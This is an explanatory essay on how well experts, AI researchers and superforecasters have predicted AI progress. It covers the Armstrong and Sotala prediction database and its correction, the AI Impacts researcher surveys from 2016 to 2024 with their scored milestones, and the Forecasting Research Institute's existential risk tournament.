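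The poll differs so much from the famous quotations partly because of a selection effect, since people who publish predictions differ from people who answer when asked. Suppose that 27 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and 73 expect it later. Those who expect it soon have more exciting news, so perhaps 9 of the 27 publish a prediction, compared with 3 of the 73. In that case, 9 of the 12 published predictions would put human-level AI within twenty years, even though 73 of the 100 researchers expect it later.

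In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the research group AI Impacts looked for this effect by comparing a collection of public predictions with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. About half of them gave later dates, and the rest were about the same. The true gap could be larger. A survey usually records the year by which someone thinks AI is more likely than not to exist, while a person who writes that AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely well before then.

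Selection probably does not fully explain the gap between the founders' predictions and those of Michie's respondents. The founders' best-known predictions date from 1957 to 1967, and by 1972 several of the field's early hopes had failed. Muehlhauser thinks that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was. Good pushed his own predicted date back by about 16 years between 1962 and 1970.

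### The database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the best-known attempt to test whether experts had any special insight into when human-level AI would arrive. It used a database that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature for predictions about AI since 1950. The search found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

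Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a survey, he took the median answer and counted it as one prediction, so the 63 people who answered Michie's question together had no more weight than one person writing an article.

Armstrong and Sotala then classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and compared the two groups. They expected experts to do badly, because predicting the date of AI has almost every feature that Shanteau associated with poor judgement. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. But 34% of the experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, and that nobody seemed to be an expert on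 when AI would arrive.

They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts could not have shown that experts were inaccurate, even with perfect data. Two groups can give similar dates because both are guessing or because both are roughly right, and no one could check which was true because human-level AI had not arrived. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate.

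A second comparison had a less obvious flaw. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were distributed in much the same way as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, including all three of the 10-year ones but only one of the 30-year ones. Failed predictions will therefore tend to have shorter horizons than predictions in general even if people's habits never change, so if the two sets look the same, those habits have probably changed.

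### How the expert comparison went wrong

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts found a more basic mistake. Grace noticed that the public database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, though it had eight for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, such as with a causal model, by a philosophical argument or by "expert authority".

The "expert authority" label seems to have covered dates that experts gave on intuition, without explanation, and predictions by non-experts who relied on expert opinion. A prediction that an expert supported with reasons, such as a trend in computer speed, would go under a different label.

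Of the predictions, 62 had the "expert authority" label and 33 did not, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala told Grace that someone must have misread the column, and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error. Armstrong and Sotala had compared predictions reached in one way with predictions reached in other ways, and reported it as a comparison between experts and non-experts.

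As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Good each count as an expert in at least one entry and as a non-expert in another. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter count as non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counts as an expert.

Mixing the groups hides differences between them. If AI researchers expected to wait 40 years and everyone else expected to wait 20, but a quarter of each list belonged in the other, the lists would average 35 and 25 years, halving the difference. Grace did not have time to sort all 95 entries, but at a glance she saw about ten that were obviously doubtful and about thirty more that were doubtful for other reasons. Her correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts give the same dates, but it doesn't prove that they give different ones.

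Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the mistake in 2014, reporting that the standard deviation of predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Copies of both papers still circulate with the claim uncorrected.

### What the regrouped figures show

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the database. It removed duplicates, survey results, and predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart, which left 65 predictions. It then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers (who work specifically on general AI), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups for a new analysis, which Grace published with her correction.

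| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose the 10–25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers did, and their answers looked more like those of futurists. AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own analysis of predictions made since 2000, where the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for people in none of these groups. The groups do seem to differ, although Armstrong noted that every group except this last one still favoured the 10–25-year range.

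These percentages come from very few predictions. They match groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13% for "others" is one person. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers thought alike, AGI researchers would still lead by this much by chance about one time in nine.

The figures also can't show why the groups differ. AGI researchers may have learned something from their work that supports an early date, or people who already believed AGI was near may have been more willing to make it their career. The figures can't show who is right either, since none of the four median dates has passed.

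Kurzweil is the one forecaster in the database with something closer to a track record. In 1999 he published a book with many predictions about technology in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements, recruited nine volunteers to judge them, and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. About 42% of the volunteers' 531 judgements were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions, but they had no baseline forecast to compare it with.

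### Dreyfus, the outsider

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He had no background in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues classify him only as "an intelligent outsider". But they grade him much higher than the Dartmouth group and call many of his predictions "astoundingly prescient".

Dreyfus saw a repeating pattern in AI research, in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, because people rely on context and on mental processes they are not aware of. Michie's 1973 article gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a computer can't work out from grammar alone who "they"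 are. If councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, "they" means the councilmen. If "they" advocated revolution, it means the women.

Dreyfus was right about the difficulties facing the AI of his time but wrong about whether researchers could overcome them. Armstrong and colleagues criticize him for taking his argument too far. He suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought people would eventually have to look beyond digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess, translate most passages into understandable text, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Today's language models, which also run on digital computers, routinely handle sentences like Winograd's, so this part of his argument looks even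 weaker now.

Three authors graded Dreyfus's claims when they already knew how AI had developed, and few of those claims came with a date that anyone could check. When Armstrong announced the paper online, a commenter objected that they had probably chosen Dreyfus because he was partly right. Someone replied that the Dartmouth proposal was famous too, and that it had been very wrong. The objection still matters for drawing lessons about outsiders, because many people dismissed AI in the 1960s, and the success of the most memorable critic doesn't show how often such critics are right.

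It is unclear whether anyone at the time could have known to trust Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues think readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible, since he was contradicting the field's leading researchers without relevant expertise. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he himself would have found it persuasive, but says he can't be confident of that.

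## Surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

There is good reason to ask researchers who publish on AI about its future. They know which methods work and which problems remain unsolved, and they often hear about new results early, from colleagues and at conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, argue that this familiarity puts researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses", but add that, as far as they know, these researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting in general.

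Most older predictions came from people who had chosen to publish them. In 2016 AI Impacts began asking researchers for theirs, which largely avoids that selection effect. It has asked nearly the same questions since, so the surveys can also show whether researchers' answers are consistent, even when nobody can yet check them against events.

### Who answered and what they said

Katja Grace has led all four surveys.

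| Date of survey | Researchers invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of recent authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Recent authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors from 2023 at the same six | 2,052 | 10% |

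The response rate has fallen with each survey. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 21% for the first and 17% for the second. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents.

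AI Impacts tries to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they take part in its surveys. In 2023 it offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Women still responded at only about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. Respondents from Asian universities expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

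Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This gap matters more for the case in researchers' favour, since the survey is most likely to miss the people who see the newest systems first.

Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. Two are about AI in general. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outdo human workers at every task. The other is about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

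AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can be earlier than most respondents would choose. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 100%, 30% and 20%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

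| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its failure to arrive says little about their skill.

### Scoring the milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as winning the World Series of Poker and folding laundry as well as a person can. About six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) scored the median forecast for each.

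Respondents had predicted when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded AI labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore couldn't see what labs could do in private, so he counted a milestone as met only if a lab had publicly achieved it. He allowed labs a year to do the work, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey.

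Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Levermore compared this with the scores they would have received if they had predicted every milestone earlier or later, or if their dates had been shuffled among the milestones. The table adds two simple baselines.

| Forecast for the 32 milestones | Brier score |
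|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.21 |
| A 31% chance for every milestone | 0.215 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| A 50% chance for every milestone | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The researchers' dates, shuffled | 0.31 |

The 31% baseline is the share of milestones that AI eventually met, 10 out of 32. Someone who knew nothing about the individual milestones and gave 31% for each would have scored 0.3125 × 0.6875, or about 0.215. The researchers beat this score by only 1 or 2%.

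Nobody could have used that baseline in 2016, because the 31% was known only afterward. Someone guessing a single rate then might have picked 10% or 50%, which would have scored 0.26 or 0.25 respectively. So the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace of progress about right, though they showed much less ability to predict which milestones would come first.

Levermore's shuffled score of 0.31 makes that ability look greater than it was. He shuffled the dates only once, and that shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Between about 5% and 11% of shuffles would score at least as well as the researchers did, depending on how one treats forecasts below 10%. This is weak evidence that researchers knew which tasks were easier.

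The totals, 9 expected and 10 met, are also close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, researchers gave AI even odds of beating the best human players of the mobile game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but it still hadn't by 2023. They expected it to take until 2026 to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but by Alexander's grading it could do so in 2022.

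### The 22 milestones left over

AI has met some of the other 22 milestones since Levermore's analysis. The researchers gave AI even odds of writing a good high school history essay by 2023. Levermore counted this milestone as unmet in February 2023. Alexander graded the same list a few months later and counted it as met in 2023.

If Levermore had counted the essay milestone as met, the researchers would have scored 0.24, worse than the 0.23 for a baseline of 11 in 32. Part of the penalty would have come from his method, which converts even odds at seven years into only a 10% chance at five and a half. Levermore acknowledged that his judgements were somewhat subjective, and his 90% confidence interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15.

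The researchers were further off about the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In 2016 they gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best human entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The 2022 respondents came much closer, with a median date of 2027.

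Two milestones about songs, each given even odds of being met by 2026, are harder to judge. One requires a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, but a song could be good enough and still not chart. The other requires a song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift, and listeners may disagree about whether a song qualifies.

A better test of the 2016 forecasts is becoming possible, because researchers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being met within ten years, by 2026. They gave nine of them at least a 90% chance. Levermore had counted four of those nine as met by 2023. The other five were providing phone banking, beating the best players of *StarCraft* and of *Angry Birds*, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about one of the nine should turn out wrong. If most of these five are still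 unmet, the researchers were overconfident about games and robots, even though they were far too cautious about mathematics.

### Milestones already met in 2022

In 2022 AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones, including some that AI had arguably already met. Alexander found that the new respondents gave future dates for several of these.

The clearest case is poker, where an AI called Pluribus beat leading players at Texas hold 'em in 2019, including a World Series champion. Three judges agreed that this satisfied the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but respondents to the 2022 survey gave it a median date of 2027. By Alexander's grading, AI reached two other milestones in 2021, sorting unfamiliar objects into groups and writing simple Python code. Respondents put them in 2025.

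Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past, and took the question to mean something harder. Alexander tested this explanation using five milestones that, in the judges' view, AI first met with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey. These were still in the future when people answered, and respondents put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

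In total, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. This count partly reflects when Alexander was writing, which weakens it as evidence that the respondents were pessimistic. The earliest of their median dates was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet have been late.

He also found that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met as early as they were, which is harder to dismiss. Even without the three that were already met, that leaves at least five surprises among 29 milestones, when calibrated forecasters should expect about three at most. But the surprises weren't independent, because ChatGPT produced nearly all of them at once. It's also debatable whether ChatGPT really answered factual questions better than an expert in 2022. The result shows that respondents failed to foresee one very capable system,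 and perhaps that many of them hadn't kept up with progress outside their own specialism, which they may have had no professional reason to follow.

Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to happen with the order in which they happened. The correlation was 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

He suggests an explanation for why the 2016 forecasts look so much better. Respondents may have chosen a wait that seemed to suit the difficulty of the task, regardless of the date, as in the old joke, known as Platt's Law, that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. In 2016 they predicted that AI would be able to write essays in seven years, which happened to be right. People who gave the same sort of answer in 2022 were bound to predict too late a date.

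The surveys allow a rough check of this theory. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' predicted dates would have stayed the same if they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, and moved six years later if they always predicted the same wait. The date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these outcomes. This is awkward for the researchers because AI advanced quickly in those six years, which should, if anything, have made their predicted dates earlier.

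### The same question in different words

AI Impacts randomly gives respondents one of two versions of each question about dates. Half name the year by which they think something will have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half estimate the chance that it will happen within a certain number of years. The two versions should lead to matching answers.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed depending on whether the surveys asked for a year or a probability. In 2016, respondents who had to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while those who had to say how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. In 2023, respondents who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34.

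The same thing happened with some of the narrower milestones. People asked to name a year gave AI even odds of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while people asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so they give both equal weight.

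Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, an even larger gap. Yet full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because it is hard to see which occupation could be left if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues consider several explanations. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who get the automation question must first estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind that the word "tasks" does not. Some people may also think of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may estimate when AI will be adopted despite the instructions.

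All of these are plausible, but none makes the headline date reliable. A newspaper could cite the 2023 survey and report that AI researchers expect a wait of 17, 34 or 93 years. Someone with a settled view about when machines will be able to do all human work would not shift their estimate by decades in response to such changes. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never considered the question and came up with an answer on the spot.

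In the 2023 survey, neither the time respondents had spent in the field nor how often other researchers cited them had a significant effect on when they expected HLMI. Counting only the most distinguished researchers as experts would therefore probably not make the forecast much earlier or later.

### Thirteen years earlier after fourteen months

In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. The HLMI date had moved by only one year in the previous six years.

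Some of this change could have come from surveying different people, since AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six. But where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents from the original two conferences had views very similar to everyone else's. The question's wording didn't produce the change either, since even the 2023 version that gave the later forecast had a figure of 34 years, compared with the combined 37 years of 2022.

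Changing a forecast can also be a sign of good judgement, and researchers had reason to change theirs because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys. The size of the change is harder to justify. On average, the 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. One might expect evidence that brought HLMI 13 years closer to have brought more of the steps towards it closer too. Researchers might answer that they learned less from ChatGPT about any one task than about how many tasks a single system could handle.

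In December 2024 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Every survey since 2016 has given an earlier date than the one before. Forecasters who can predict which way their forecast will move next should move it now, so a run of changes in one direction suggests that researchers have been reacting too slowly. Three changes are too few to prove this, especially since one was only a single year. Extrapolating from them also means assuming that the next surprise will resemble the last.

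### What the average is worth

Researchers' individual answers vary so widely that most of them must be well off the mark. Grace and colleagues point out that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, because some people err early and others late. How well this works depends on how much the errors have in common. If each person's typical error is $s$, any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, and $N$ people answer, then the average has a typical error of

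$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

Suppose 1,700 researchers answer and the typical one is wrong by 20 years. If their errors are independent, the average will be off by only about six months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it will be off by about 10 years, and asking another million researchers wouldn't help.

The surveys suggest that researchers share a lot of error. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two wordings of the HLMI question. Roughly 850 people answered each version, and the two groups should have held much the same views, but their pooled answers were 17 years apart. Averaging removed most of the differences between individuals but not the effect of the wording.

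AI Impacts accepts much of this. In the *FAQ*, Grace lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as a serious limitation and says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But she argues that such guesses are unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or rush it into use is already acting on a view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

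Alexander similarly concludes that a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is poor but better than nothing. He also worries that people who hear "we don't know" will take it as permission to keep believing that human-level AI must be close, or that it must be far away. They will reject the researchers' date for its biases and replace it with an untested one of their own.

These are good reasons to include the surveys among the evidence, but much weaker reasons to trust any particular year they forecast. The best-supported result is that researchers got the overall pace of the 2016 milestones about right, and even that comes from a single set of forecasts that has been scored only once.

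The surveys are more dependable as a record of what researchers think, particularly about the risks. In 2023 AI Impacts asked three versions of a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on a few worried specialists. In December 2024 the median answer to the most general version rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio.

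Nobody can check how accurate those probabilities are. But Grace says people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about such an outcome, and a survey can refute that claim even if its respondents are poor forecasters.

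## AI specialists and superforecasters forecasting the same questions

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest with cash prizes for forecasting AI systems' scores on several benchmarks. For MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. Forecasters with money at stake can therefore be badly wrong about AI even a year ahead. Testing whether AI specialists would do better requires both groups to forecast the same questions.

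### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran such a comparison from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It was called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it was mainly about threats to humanity's survival and participants had to try to change each other's minds. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, although the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two numbers.

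Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team spent about six months defining what each question meant, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" referred to anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

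Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of domain experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and domain experts could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words of explanation in total.

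Every participant estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection from a set of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI experiment would cost, and a few people answered all 45.

Because the institute could not reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, it paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. It wanted to test whether skill at predicting other people's views is an early sign of accuracy about the distant future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. That is one advantage over a survey of AI researchers, many of whom may never have considered the question.

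### Equal overall, unequal on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant.

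The two groups differed much more on AI. The institute reported the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
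| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a yearly competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The squared error for this one outcome is

$$(1-0.086)^2 \approx 0.84 \quad\text{for the domain experts}$$

$$(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95 \quad\text{for the superforecasters}$$

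The domain experts were less wrong, but both groups did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have had a squared error of 0.25. The squared errors also understate the difference between the groups. The domain experts had considered the result about 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so it counts as evidence for their judgement by the same ratio.

Across all four results, the average squared error is 0.58 for the domain experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. That gap is large, but if all 38 questions counted equally, it would change the overall average by only about 0.025. Slightly worse forecasts by the domain experts on the other 34 questions could easily cancel that out, so the two groups can be equally accurate overall even if there is a real difference in their accuracy on AI.

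### How much four results can prove

Events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the domain experts' judgement was bad.

The four results are more informative together. The percentages for the benchmarks appear to be the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A well-calibrated forecaster guesses too low on some questions and too high on others, so these chances should average about 50% over many questions. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time.

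But the results were not independent. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and similar advances in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks. If one wave of progress produced all four results, they count as a single outcome, and the chance of such bad luck rises to about 25% for the domain experts and 10% for the superforecasters. The true chances probably lie between these figures and those that assume independence. The domain experts may have been reasonable forecasters caught out by an unusually fast period of progress. This explanation is less convincing for the superforecasters.

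The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so the four results may not be typical of the AI questions as a whole.

The results for climate technology suggest another explanation for the domain experts' lead. Both groups were too optimistic about it, and the domain experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
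| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Domain experts in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The AI specialists' better forecasts may reflect detailed knowledge of how language models were improving, or only a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from the technology they study. Two climate outcomes are too few to determine which explanation is right, but they show why the AI results alone don't establish that specialists are better forecasters of technology in general.

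### Which specialists took part

The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble recruiting domain experts for its tournament. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The people who signed up were not necessarily representative of their fields, according to the tournament report as quoted by readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

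About 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have long considered advanced AI one of the world's most serious dangers. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, and some may have followed AI more closely because of this concern. But a random sample of AI researchers would probably have included a smaller share of effective altruists and might have given different answers.

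The AI figures also come from fewer than 80 people, because the 80 domain experts included specialists in biological threats and nuclear weapons (Karger recalled about ten nuclear specialists). Each person had to answer only a selection of the shorter-run questions, so probably even fewer AI specialists answered any one of them.

Of the domain experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that a forecasting tournament is an odd thing for a working scientist to join, so those who join and stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. Nobody has tested this. Participants who commented gave simpler reasons for losing interest. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a teammate to reply.

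### Losing to simple rules

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual participants were no more accurate than the simple methods of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes losing to the rules less embarrassing, because a rule that in effect gives every disaster a 0% chance gets a perfect score until a disaster happens.

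Still, neither group showed forecasting skill on these questions. Participants knew more than the public, but on average their forecasts were no more accurate than a line drawn through past data.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, an improvement more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was only weak evidence that even the median beat a forecast of "no change", and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. This is a reason for anyone who wants advice on next year's technology to start from the trend and then ask several people why it might not continue.

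### Short-term accuracy and the risk of extinction

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show which group's long-term forecasts to trust more. The groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.

When the institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, every correlation was close to zero. Few questions had resolved, and luck must have affected the accuracy scores a lot, so the comparison could have missed a weak link. But the results so far don't justify preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate because they have good records, or the AI specialists' higher one because they were less wrong about mathematics.

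The other proposed test did favour the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This skill shows that they understood the other participants, which may or may not help in predicting catastrophe or extinction.

Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers say that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They also overestimated how worried others were about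 the long run. Participants also blamed the format. One said that he had often changed his mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread where people reply days apart.

In a later project of Karger's, 22 people with opposing views on AI spent more time on the subject, perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. A worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Karger thinks that by the end they understood each other's arguments. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. By their own estimates, even the best of these questions would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

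The sceptics and the worried group gave similar long-run forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some similarly terrible outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come, which is hard to settle with forecasts that resolve within a few years.

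Very small probabilities are also an unreliable record of what people believe. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage lowered the typical estimate by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less prone to this, because the domain experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold difference between 3% and 0.38%.

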